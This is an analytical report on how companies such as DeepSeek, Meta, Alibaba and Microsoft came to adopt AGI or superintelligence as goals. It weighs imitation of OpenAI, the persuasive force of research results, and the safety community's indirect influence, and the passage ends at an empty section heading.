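# Firms that took up AGI and superintelligence as goals without founders from the AI-risk community

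## The question and the firms it concerns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence (sometimes ASI) is AI that far exceeds people at those tasks. For years, the best-known companies that had declared either one a goal were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders had engaged early with the argument that such systems could cause a catastrophe.

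From 2023, companies with quite different origins declared AGI as a goal. High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou, China, announced in April 2023 that it would form an independent research body to "explore the essence of AGI", as Xu (2023) reported in *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks*. That body became the AI developer DeepSeek. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, head of the social network company Meta, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that the company's long-term vision was "to build general intelligence". Eddie Wu, who runs the Chinese online retailer Alibaba and its cloud-computing business, told analysts in February 2025 that "our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI", according to Fortune (2025).

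None of these three companies came from the community that had spent two decades warning about AGI. This report covers how they adopted it as a goal anyway.

### The safety community and the AI-risk founders

The safety community consists of the researchers, writers, funders and organisations that have argued since about 2000 that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and have worked to prevent one. Its members include Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and one of the earliest proponents of that view, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on the problem. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), an essay on Alibaba's turn to superintelligence, cites both men as examples of figures who have no equivalent in China.

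An AI-risk founder is one who had adopted the safety community's arguments, or closely engaged with them, before starting the firm. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, had discussed the dangers of machine superintelligence in his doctoral thesis on the subject. OpenAI started in December 2015. One of its founders, Elon Musk, had publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the risks, in 2014. Another, Sam Altman, had written in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei, who started Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff in 2021, had co-written the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

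A firm counts if it has one such founder, though the others may have wanted something else. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* quotes Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* on DeepMind. According to the quoted passage, Legg moved among people who hoped to merge humans with AGI, Mustafa Suleyman wanted to solve social problems, and Demis Hassabis wanted to make fundamental discoveries about the universe.

Musk's later company xAI and Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence fall outside the question because both men had engaged with AI risk before founding them.

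### What the firms mean by the words

Companies use "AGI" and "superintelligence" loosely, and some of them mean less than the definitions above. Suleyman (2025), by then head of Microsoft's AI division, starts close to those definitions in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describing AGI as the point at which AI can match human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond that. But Microsoft proposes to build a "humanist" superintelligence that tends towards the "domain specific" and has limits on its autonomy. The main example is medical diagnosis. A system that diagnoses better than any doctor but does little else would not be a superintelligence in the sense used here.

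Wu has defined AGI in more than one way. In a September 2025 speech, translated in full in the Geopolitechs newsletter post *Alibaba CEO*, he said AGI has "human-like general cognitive abilities" and that its purpose is to free people from 80% of routine work. He said ASI goes beyond human cognition and improves itself. In an earlier remark, quoted in the newsletter ChinaTalk, he described AGI as performing more than 80% of human capabilities. That 80% threshold is some way short of nearly all human capabilities.

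Zuckerberg made superintelligence Meta's goal in a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025. The letter sets no threshold for what counts as superintelligence. It describes an assistant, used through devices such as glasses, that knows its users deeply and helps them reach their goals and be better friends.

Chinese sources are also ambiguous because the usual Chinese term for AGI can mean "general-purpose AI", a system that handles several kinds of task. The reading one chooses affects how early one dates the goal in China. CSET's *China’s Cognitive AI Research*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the state's intention to build AGI to a national plan of 2017. In ChinaTalk's essay, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, the sceptic replies that the government's priorities at that time were narrow, such as facial recognition and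 autonomous driving. According to the sceptic, the top leadership first used the term in spring 2023, and a state newspaper then explained it as AI that can do multiple tasks. DeepSeek's goal is less ambiguous. When the fund High-Flyer named the new company in May 2023, it stressed "real human-level artificial intelligence", as the journalist Yu Lili (于, 2023) reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, an interview with the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

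### Why the answer matters

People who warn that superintelligence is dangerous also spread the idea that it is possible. If companies took up the goal of building it because of such warnings, or because of people the warnings had drawn into the field, then the safety community's publicity helped start or speed up a race, and its silence might have prevented or delayed that race. Publicity does less of this harm, and silence would prevent less of it, if companies adopt the goal without the community's influence.

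Any answer rests on a counterfactual, a judgement about what would have happened without some actual event or group. That judgement has to cover timing, because if a company would have turned to AGI anyway but five years later, whatever moved it still sped up the change by five years. The effect of silence can also differ between the past and the future. It might have kept a laboratory from forming in 2005, but today it would not remove any product that rivals can already see and buy.

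### What counts as adopting the goal

A company can adopt AGI as a goal by announcing it publicly, reorganising, spending money or hiring, and it may do one of these without the others.

Statements are the easiest evidence to assign a date to, but they commit a firm to the least and vary with the audience. On the day Wu told analysts that AGI came first, Alibaba published remarks by him that never use the term, in *Alibaba: Scale Up AI Investments in Three Areas Over the Next Three Years* (Alibaba Group, 2025). In them, Wu promises that Alibaba will spend more on cloud and AI infrastructure in three years than it did in the previous decade, and he justifies the spending by customer demand and the gains to Alibaba's existing businesses.

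Reorganisations show more commitment, though a unit's work may be less ambitious than its name suggests. Meta merged its two advanced AI divisions alongside its January 2024 statement. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, described the merger as a bid to catch up with OpenAI and other rivals. GeekWire reported that Amazon made Rohit Prasad its head scientist for artificial general intelligence in mid-2023. But in an email to staff about the new team, chief executive Andy Jassy described its job as building Amazon's most ambitious large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

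A firm may invest well before it declares AGI a goal. According to Yu, High-Flyer put 1 billion yuan into a computing cluster with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, two years before it announced an AGI effort. A firm may also fund another company's attempt. Microsoft had put about $14 billion into OpenAI by early 2025, according to ChinaTalk. Its contract with OpenAI kept it from pursuing AGI itself, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*. Microsoft made its own declaration after the two companies renegotiated, so the late date reflects the contract and is weak evidence of when its managers began to want AGI.

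Meta's hiring and largest spending came after it first stated its goal. In April 2025, after Meta's Llama 4 models got a lukewarm reception, Zuckerberg asked Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, for advice. Wang replied with a memo that prioritized a small number of very strong researchers, and Zuckerberg soon chose him to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes these events and reports that Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025.

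### Three ways the safety community could have reached a firm

A firm was directly exposed if its decision-makers had contact with the safety community's people or writings before the firm took up AGI or superintelligence as a goal. For example, a hypothetical phone maker would count if its chief executive read Bostrom's book and opened an AGI laboratory the next year.

Exposure through staff happens when a firm hires people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or safety organisations. In this case, the phone maker's chief executive has read nothing on the subject, but a research director newly hired from DeepMind persuades the board that the firm should aim for AGI.

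Indirect dependence requires no contact at all. The firm's adoption of the goal depends on the safety community only because it depends on a rival that the community helped to bring about. Nobody at the phone maker has heard of AI risk. It opens its laboratory because customers are leaving for ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, and OpenAI would not have existed without the community. (Whether that last clause is true of the real OpenAI is a large question of its own.)

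It is easier to show that an executive encountered arguments about AI risk than that the arguments influenced a decision, because someone can read a book about AI risk and start an AGI team for unrelated reasons. Contact with the arguments therefore counts as evidence of influence only if it came before the decision, and it is stronger evidence if the person cited the arguments at the time. For instance, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Wang warned in November 2026 that humanity may lose control of superintelligence. Meta had by then been pursuing superintelligence for more than a year, so the warning is not evidence of how it came to do so.

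### The firms and their dates

The table gives the earliest public statement found for each firm. Earlier ones may exist, especially for the three Chinese start-ups Zhipu, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, because ChinaTalk's essay on the state of the debate in early 2025 quotes their leaders without dates. Xu dates High-Flyer's announcement to 14 April 2023, while Yu dates it to 11 April.

| Firm | Earliest public statement found | Who led the effort | That person's background | Source for the statement |
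|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | April 2023 (AGI) | Liang Wenfeng | Studied AI; founded the hedge fund High-Flyer | Xu; Yu |
| Amazon | Mid-2023 (AGI, in a job title) | Rohit Prasad, until the end of 2025 | Head scientist of the Alexa voice assistant | GeekWire |
| Meta | 18 January 2024 (general intelligence); 30 July 2025 (superintelligence) | Mark Zuckerberg; from 2025 also Alexandr Wang | Founder of Facebook; co-founder of Scale AI | VentureBeat; Meta |
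| Zhipu | By early 2025 (AGI) | Tang Jie | Computer science professor at Tsinghua University | ChinaTalk |
| Moonshot AI | By early 2025 (AGI) | Yang Zhilin | Language-model researcher with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon | ChinaTalk |
| MiniMax | By early 2025 (AGI) | Yan Junjie | Former executive at the computer-vision firm SenseTime | ChinaTalk |
| Alibaba | 20 February 2025 (AGI); 24 September 2025 (ASI) | Eddie Wu | One of Alibaba's founders; ran its advertising platform | Fortune; Geopolitechs |
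| Microsoft | 6 November 2025 (superintelligence) | Mustafa Suleyman; by August 2026 Ali Farhadi | Co-founder of DeepMind; former head of the Allen Institute for AI | Suleyman |

Suleyman complicates Microsoft's inclusion because he helped found one of the three firms used for contrast. He joined Microsoft only in March 2024, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. Microsoft stays on the list because its own founders did not come from the AI-risk community, but it is the clearest case of a firm that may have been exposed to that community through its staff. Suleyman's team has since come under new leadership. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, reports that Farhadi describes its long-term mission as self-sufficiency in AI, a more ordinary corporate aim than the one Suleyman announced.

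Every date in the table that can be established falls after the release of ChatGPT. This is consistent with OpenAI's success having prompted the other firms to pursue AGI, but also with some of these people having wanted AGI for years and ChatGPT having only made it respectable to say so, or easier to pay for. Liang told Yu that for insiders the shock had come in 2012, with the image-recognition program AlexNet, and that after OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 the need for a great deal of computing power was clear. He said this in 2023, with hindsight, but the 2021 chip purchase gives it some support.

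### The explanations

Judging by the dates, the first explanation to consider is rivalry with OpenAI, which covers two motives. In information-based imitation, a firm copies a rival because it takes the rival's action as evidence about what will work. In rivalry-based imitation, it copies to avoid falling behind, whatever it believes about the merits. A firm with the first motive should lose interest if the evidence turns bad, while a firm with the second should carry on as long as its competitors do.

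Another possible explanation is that a firm's leaders became convinced on their own, by the results of AI research or through an older interest in machine intelligence, that AGI was possible and worth building. Spending or recorded statements from before November 2022 would support this.

Executives may instead have picked up the goal from the safety community, through what they read or the people they hired. In some firms, "AGI" may be a label for something else, such as a better voice assistant or more cloud capacity, or a way to attract researchers and investors. In those cases, what a firm builds after announcing the goal is better evidence of its aims than the announcement.

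These explanations overlap, and rivalry is the hardest to separate from the safety community's influence. Even if the record proves that a company took up AGI to keep pace with OpenAI, the community may still have played an indirect part. If OpenAI would not have existed without the community, the company would not have had that rival to chase, unless another laboratory had taken OpenAI's place.

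## The case that rivalry and AI's own results were enough

There are two arguments that the later firms would have taken up AGI as a goal without any help from people worried about AI risk. The imitation argument is that ChatGPT's success led OpenAI's rivals to copy its goal along with its product. The direct-persuasion argument is that published results convinced technically able outsiders that AGI was within reach, whatever their competitors were doing. Both are reconstructions, since writers have defended only parts of each, usually while discussing the AI race or technology in general rather than why a particular company chose its goal.

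### Copying OpenAI

The imitation argument has four premises:

1. ChatGPT gave other companies strong evidence that a general-purpose language model could attract a mass audience and a great deal of investment.
2. OpenAI had said for years that it wanted to build AGI, so its rivals could see the goal as well as the product.
3. Companies copy a successful competitor when they are unsure what will work or afraid of falling behind.
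4. The companies that copied OpenAI's product copied its goal too.

If all four are true, nobody at the copying firm needs to have heard of AI risk.

In early 2023, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum stated the first premise in the discussion under *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*. The commenter wrote that ChatGPT had drawn billions into AI research from "people who otherwise would've never looked into AI". The example given was Zhu Song-Chun, a Peking University professor who had just told a Chinese Communist Party conference that China should go all-in to beat the United States to AGI. But Zhu had led a Beijing institute for general AI since 2020, so he already had the goal before ChatGPT, though ChatGPT may have made his audience more attentive.

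Decades of management research support the third premise. Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why Do Firms Imitate Each Other?*, sorted theories of business imitation into two kinds, information-based and rivalry-based. Asaba and Lieberman (1999), in *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?*, had already tried to tell the two apart by studying product launches by 48 Japanese soft-drink makers, mostly between 1985 and 1991. For each firm and month, they counted the other firms that had launched a given product in the previous six months, and estimated how those launches changed the odds that the firm would follow. If firms copy to gain information, launches by the five largest companies should matter most, since smaller firms assume that the largest ones know the market. If firms copy out of rivalry, they should respond to companies like themselves, so a brewer that sells soft drinks should follow other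 brewers.

Asaba and Lieberman found that firms entering a brand-new drink category followed the five largest companies, while launches by similar firms had no significant effect. In established categories, the largest companies had no special influence, and firms followed others from the same original industry.

Applied to AI, this suggests that in early 2023, when mass-market chatbots were new, firms copied others because they thought those firms were better informed, and that by 2025, when every large competitor had a chatbot, they copied more out of rivalry. The analogy is loose because OpenAI was much smaller than Meta or Alibaba, so its rivals would have had to treat it as well informed because of its results rather than its size. The two motives can also lead to the same move. Axios' *Meta joins general intelligence quest* (2024) described Meta as joining Google and the Microsoft-OpenAI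 alliance in pursuing general intelligence. OpenAI had the most striking product, but Google was Meta's closest competitor in advertising, so Meta's announcement fits either motive.

*Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (Haunschild, 1996) may explain why the copying did not begin in 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3. The paper studies how companies choose an investment bank to advise them on acquisitions, and separates three habits: copying what is common, copying firms with certain traits, and copying whatever seems to have worked for others. Companies kept copying what had worked only when the outcomes were highly salient. GPT-3 impressed researchers and programmers, but ChatGPT was a success that any chief executive could see.

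Imitation can also spread a goal on very little evidence. Economists describe an "information cascade", in which each manager has some private information and can see what other managers do, but not what they know. The first adopter's choice reveals something about what that manager knows. Later managers may give the earlier choices so much weight that they ignore their own doubts, and after that, new adoptions add no information. If this happened with AGI, five companies declaring the goal would be hardly better evidence than two that it is achievable.

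DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), gave a broader account, in which three pressures make organisations in the same field grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organisations that a firm depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads a firm to copy others that look successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members train together and take the same ideas from one employer to the next. They linked copying to ambiguous goals and uncertain technology, and AGI involves both. Zuckerberg did not have an exact definition of AGI when he made it Meta's goal, according to a Verge interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Mark Zuckerberg's new goal is creating artificial general intelligence*.

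Copying rivals also protects managers. Asaba and Lieberman note that managers seldom lose their jobs for a mistake their rivals also made, but take heavy blame if they err while their rivals get it right.

Normative pressure can support explanations other than imitation. A researcher who brings the goal of AGI from OpenAI to a new employer exposes that firm to the goal, and may have picked it up from AI-risk advocates.

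### What imitation predicts

None of these works makes predictions about AI companies. The table lists what one would expect to see in a firm acting on each motive for copying.

| Motive for copying | Timing | Wording | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Soon after a success that outsiders can see | Cites what the leader has shown to be possible | Rises with good results and falls with bad ones |
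| Rivalry | Soon after a close competitor moves, with or without new evidence | Cites competitors, customers and the danger of falling behind | Tracks competitors' budgets, even when returns look doubtful |
| Legitimacy | After several respected firms have announced the goal | Repeats the field's usual phrases and defines little | Can stay small, because the announcement itself brings approval |

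Balzano and Giachetti (2026) point out in *Revisiting speed of imitation from a competitive dynamics perspective* that how long a firm takes to copy a rival depends on its abilities as well as on its managers' decision to act or wait. A phone maker with its own designers may copy a new feature in months, while one with fewer resources takes years. So a late announcement of AGI as a goal does not show that a firm had little interest in it, particularly if a contract stood in the way, as one did at Microsoft.

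A firm's spending shows whether it is committed to a goal or states it only for legitimacy. Machokoto et al. observe that firms have a reason to match their competitors' research budgets, but also a reason to hold back, because they cannot recover money spent on research. A firm that wanted only to look modern would therefore be unlikely to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres.

But heavy spending does not show that a firm reached its view independently, because a firm that is imitating others can spend just as heavily. During the internet boom, telecommunications companies copied one another's investments in optical fibre and ended up with far more capacity than they could use, an example from Lieberman and Asaba quoted in the online review *Firms Imitate*.

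Meta's spending plans after its January 2024 announcement fit more than one row of the table. Two weeks after the announcement, the company forecast capital spending of $30 billion to $37 billion for the year, up 7% to 32% from $28.1 billion in 2023, as Fortune (2024) reported. Meta also said that its long-term AI research and product development would need growing investment in later years. The increase was too large to be a gesture, but Meta could have made it either because it had learned something from OpenAI or because it was afraid of OpenAI.

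### Why a firm would name the goal

The fourth premise of the imitation argument is the weakest. A company can copy a chatbot without promising to build AGI. When Suntory launched a honey-lemon drink in 1986, dozens of Japanese firms brought out honey drinks, but they copied only the drink. Copying a product therefore doesn't explain why AI companies also copied the goal of building AGI.

Competition for staff is one explanation. Few people know how to train the most advanced models, and the same companies try to hire them. If those people prefer to work on the most ambitious goal available, a firm that refuses to name AGI as a goal must pay them more than its competitors do or lose them. The firm therefore has a reason to name AGI even if its managers doubt that AGI is possible and its products do not require it.

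Zuckerberg told The Verge in January 2024 that Meta needed to build for general intelligence "in order to build the products that we want to build". He then said that stating the goal mattered because many of the best researchers are drawn to "more ambitious problems". Fortune (2024) reported that Google was at the time giving some leading AI staff stock worth seven figures to keep them from leaving for OpenAI. Inquirer's *Meta joins rivals in pursuit of human-level AI* concluded that Zuckerberg had made general intelligence the company's goal largely to attract engineers. That goes further than what he said, since he gave recruitment only as a reason for announcing the goal.

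His remark is also an employer's opinion about what researchers want. Evidence from researchers themselves would be better, but the 2025 hiring contest provides only a little. Fortune (2025) reported that by July Meta had made offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars to researchers at OpenAI, Google, Apple and Anthropic. It called the accompanying vision of personal AI in smart glasses uninspiring and asked whether even the best-paid researchers need a mission. Meta had named AGI as its goal eighteen months earlier, so naming it had not made recruitment cheap. Researchers may not have believed in Meta's mission and wanted more money to join, which would fit the labour-market explanation, or they may have cared mostly about pay and little about the goal. Knowing who turned down a higher offer to work on a more ambitious project, and how many did so, would help to settle this.

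If this explanation is right, firms' stated goals should also grow over time. Once every large laboratory claims to be building AGI, the claim no longer attracts anyone, and a firm that wants to stand out has to promise something bigger. Meta's move from general intelligence in 2024 to superintelligence in 2025 fits this explanation, but it fits others too.

### Results that persuade by themselves

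The argument that AI's own results persuaded firms directly starts with earlier events and does not depend on rivalry. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network built by three researchers at the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples, although it had been trained only to predict the next word in a text. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam.

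From these results the argument runs as follows:

1. The results showed that larger networks with more data and computing power did more kinds of task, and did them better.
2. Outsiders could check this for themselves by reading the papers or using the models.
3. A technically able person could extend the trend to human-level AI without reading anything about AI risk.
4. Such a person, if they also controlled enough money, had ordinary reasons to try building it, such as profit, curiosity or prestige.

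The nearest thing to a published defence of this view is *The future of AI is already written*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that innovation only appears to be a series of free choices. *Water Above the Ocean* reuses their water metaphor to explain how its own technological determinism differs from theirs. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago summarises the Mechanize essay as saying that you can't beat them, so you might as well join them. He rejects its position and says that people can still steer which technologies come first.

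The Mechanize essay is about which technologies humanity will develop, so applying it to companies' goals requires a further assumption. Even if someone was bound to build large language models, Alibaba was not necessarily bound to describe its purpose as AGI.

Companies that all respond to the same published result will look alike without having copied one another. Asaba and Lieberman note that the soft-drink makers in their data may have launched similar products because they were all reacting to the same change in the market. Balzano and Giachetti use the word "imitation" only for a deliberate response to an identifiable competitor. By that standard, a founder who read the GPT-3 paper in 2020 and began buying chips was not imitating OpenAI, because the two firms did not yet compete. Liang Wenfeng describes his own path in roughly those terms.

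The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and AlexNet gives that premise little support. Many capable engineers saw the result and went on to build face recognition, medical imaging and better advertising. They learned that neural networks worked, which is a much weaker conclusion than that AGI was near. GPT-3 supports the premise better, because a single model handled many tasks that OpenAI had not trained it for separately. GPT-4 is the most impressive of the three but the least useful as evidence about motives, because it was both a published result and a competitor's product, and OpenAI withheld the details of how it had built it. A firm's statement that GPT-4 convinced it can therefore support either argument.

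### The people who produced the results

The main objection to both arguments is that OpenAI made ChatGPT, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and some of its founders had engaged with AI risk before starting it. The forum commenter who credited ChatGPT with drawing in billions also said that the safety community "has created the AGI race". On this view, the later firms depended indirectly on that community for both OpenAI's results and OpenAI as a rival.

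Defenders can reply that published results persuade readers regardless of what the researchers believed. An engineer who reads the GPT-3 paper learns the same thing about how performance changes as a model grows, whether the people who trained the model feared AGI or had never thought about it. Some of the results also came from other institutions. AlexNet was university work, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design underlying the GPT models, in 2017.

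The reply rebuts the claim that AI-risk advocates had to persuade the later firms. It doesn't rule out that those firms depended on the advocates indirectly, since somebody had to produce GPT-3 before anyone could learn from it. It is also unclear whether firms developing the technology would have adopted AGI as a goal. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an essay that imagines a world without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, describes other firms scaling up language models later than they really did and thinking of the work as "data plumbing".

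### What would count against each argument

According to both arguments, some cause was enough to make firms adopt the goal, so the strongest evidence against either argument would be firms that were exposed to its proposed cause but did not adopt the goal.

Companies that competed with OpenAI, could afford to follow it and still declined to pursue AGI would count against the imitation argument. Some theories of competition predict such companies. *Competition or Imitation?*, by Barnett, Xiao and Zhou, contrasts the institutional theory of DiMaggio and Powell with ecological theory, in which competition makes organisations differ as each looks for a position where stronger rivals do not crowd it out. One firm that declined could be an exception, but several would mean that ChatGPT's success does not explain the choice without some further difference between the firms. Evidence that a firm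 spent money on AGI, or recorded an intention to build it, before November 2022 would count against imitation more directly.

The argument that AI's results persuaded firms directly would be weaker if the people who made the decision had no technical knowledge, or if a firm did nothing for two years after GPT-3 and then announced AGI as a goal within months of ChatGPT. It would also be weaker if internal documents discussed competitors and customers but no research results, or if technically able leaders had studied the same results and chosen narrower aims. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the idea of a US-China AGI race misleading and says that China's strategy favours long-term development goals. If the same is true of Chinese companies, many people who could read the GPT-3 paper drew a different conclusion from it.

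A record from the time could also undermine both arguments if it showed that a firm's leader got the goal from Bostrom's book, or from a researcher hired from OpenAI, before deciding to pursue it.

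## The case that the goal came from the safety community through OpenAI and DeepMind

According to the inheritance argument, the safety community helped to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI, those laboratories made AGI respectable and showed progress towards it, and later firms copied them. On this view, even if OpenAI's success led other companies to pursue AGI, OpenAI itself got the goal from the safety community.

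Defenders of the argument usually write about OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, so they have mostly covered its first two steps. Explaining the step from those laboratories to Meta or Alibaba requires drawing on the theory of imitation.

### The people who make the argument

Altman has credited the community. On 3 February 2023 he posted on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces the rest of the post, in which Altman wrote that Yudkowsky got "many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind raise money when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and was "critical in the decision to start openai".

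Altman knew firsthand why he started OpenAI, so his remark is good evidence on that point. It is weaker evidence about DeepMind, which he did not run. He also had a motive to exaggerate, because Yudkowsky had been accusing people like him of bringing about humanity's death, and saying that Yudkowsky had caused the danger himself was an effective reply.

About a week earlier, two members of the community, Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, had come to a similar view of it. They had decided to close the office they ran in Berkeley, California, for people working on catastrophic risks. In messages to colleagues, which they later published as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), they wrote that the community had played a "pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They thought it had probably brought AGI a good deal closer, and said they would feel better about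 a world without the three firms, though they were uncertain. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted them in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023). He agreed about the influence, calling it "truly remarkable", but did not share their regret.

Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, makes the most detailed version of this case in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026). He argues that researchers working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, did a great deal to make AI more capable at all three firms and justified it to themselves as safety work. A commenter on his previous post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), proposed a simpler mechanism, in which anyone who draws attention to the importance of AGI will lead some listeners to race for it, either because they don't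 believe the warnings or because they think winning is the best way to reduce the danger.

Critics outside the community make a similar case, less sympathetically. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accuses the people who warn about extinction of doing their best to speed up the technology. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote the OpenAI history *Empire of AI*, spoke in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* of "quasi-religious movements" around AGI, in which some people expect it to solve all of humanity's problems and others expect it to kill everyone.

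In a passage Ngo quotes from her book, Hao goes further and calls everything OpenAI did "the opposite of inevitable". She writes that the race to build ever larger models could have started only at OpenAI. But she attributes this to its billionaire backers and Altman's skill at raising money as well as its ideology, so on her account the safety community was only partly responsible.

Parmy Olson gives more weight to the founders' own ambitions. In *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, a summary of her book *Supremacy*, she attributes the AI boom to two "utopian dreamers", Altman and Hassabis, who both wanted to build machines more intelligent than people. If they would have wanted this without the safety community, the community gave them money, contacts and urgency, but not the goal.

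### From the community to the laboratories

There is good evidence for the first step. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. The podcast episode *The Scouts* describes a 2015 gathering where people building AI, including Hassabis and OpenAI's future co-founder Sutskever, met people worried about it, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Musk. In an email of 25 May 2015, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. A commenter on that collection adds that both men had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and met its author that year. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history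 of mistrust* reports that Musk feared Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". The community therefore contributed to OpenAI both through its warnings and through DeepMind, the rival that OpenAI's founders wanted to beat. One commenter on Ngo's earlier post reads Altman's email as a bid for power rather than sincere worry, but even an insincere appeal to AI risk would have worked only because Musk took the risk seriously.

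### Respectability and results

DeepMind may have done less to make AGI respectable than its fame suggests. Ngo recalls that around 2018, two DeepMind teams founded by Legg took AGI unusually seriously for the company and had trouble hiring because of it. One was trying to build AGI and consisted mostly of engineers because few research scientists wanted to join.

OpenAI's results probably did more. While Dario Amodei worked there, he pushed the company to build larger language models, arguing in part that safety researchers needed a model that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. He led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips. He also helped publish OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed that a language model's errors fall predictably as its size, data and computing power grow. Ngo thinks the paper did much to convince academic researchers that AGI was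 plausible.

Alignment researchers also developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made these models pleasant to talk to. People compare a model's answers, and training rewards the model for giving the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike saw this as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work people could not check directly. In 2022 OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. ChatGPT used the same method. According to Ngo, it also grew out of WebGPT, a web-browsing model that some OpenAI researchers had worked on because they thought looking things up would make models more honest.

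Christiano disputes how much the method mattered. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo cites the raters' preference for the small model as evidence against this. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, replies that the model had learned to please those particular raters. If Christiano is right, a company with no interest in alignment could have built an equally popular chatbot.

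Events at DeepMind suggest that OpenAI's example did matter. DeepMind's senior scientists expected progress to come from software agents learning in virtual worlds, and the company paid little attention to the first two GPT models. Irving then joined from OpenAI, knowing that OpenAI had already built models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. In *The Infinity Machine*, a history that Ngo quotes, Sebastian Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". In 2020 Irving and a colleague, Jack Rae, began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. DeepMind already had the goal of AGI, plenty of money and access to OpenAI's papers, but it still took someone from OpenAI to persuade the company to follow. This counts against the view that published results were enough to persuade anyone who could understand them.

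The last step, from the laboratories to the later firms, has the least direct evidence. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a reply to Ngo, notes that by July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on an index that combines many benchmarks. A firm without AI-risk founders could evidently copy the leaders' models quickly. But it may have copied only the method, not the goal, either because it had no interest in AGI or because it already wanted AGI and needed a way to build it.

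### The word "superintelligence"

Another argument that the goal came from the safety community is based on the word "superintelligence". Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and by 2025 Zuckerberg, Wu and Suleyman had all made superintelligence, or ASI, a goal of their companies. If Bostrom's book popularized the term, it may also have led companies to adopt the goal.

The word "superintelligence" is older than Bostrom's book. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, which is much the same idea under another name, and Bostrom used "superintelligence" in the title of a 1998 paper. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote of "a possible first-mover effect in superintelligence", in a passage that *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes, and Legg titled his thesis *Machine Super Intelligence* the same year. The word could still have come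 from the community, since Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Legg were all part of it or close to it.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" has a similar history. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but it caught on only after Legg suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as the title of a book published in 2007.

By 2025 a company could pick up the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" from its competitors. Hagy (2023) reported in July that Musk and Altman were racing each other to build a "superintelligent" AI, two years before Zuckerberg published his letter. Meta's use of the word is therefore at least as consistent with picking it up through OpenAI as with reading Bostrom.

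A borrowed word is also weak evidence of a company's motives. "Robot" comes from a 1920 play by Karel Čapek in which artificial workers wipe out humanity, but carmakers did not automate their factories because of the play. It would be stronger evidence if a firm repeated ideas specific to the safety community, such as Bostrom's claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Zuckerberg's letter describes something very different, an assistant that helps people to be better friends.

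### Descent and dependence

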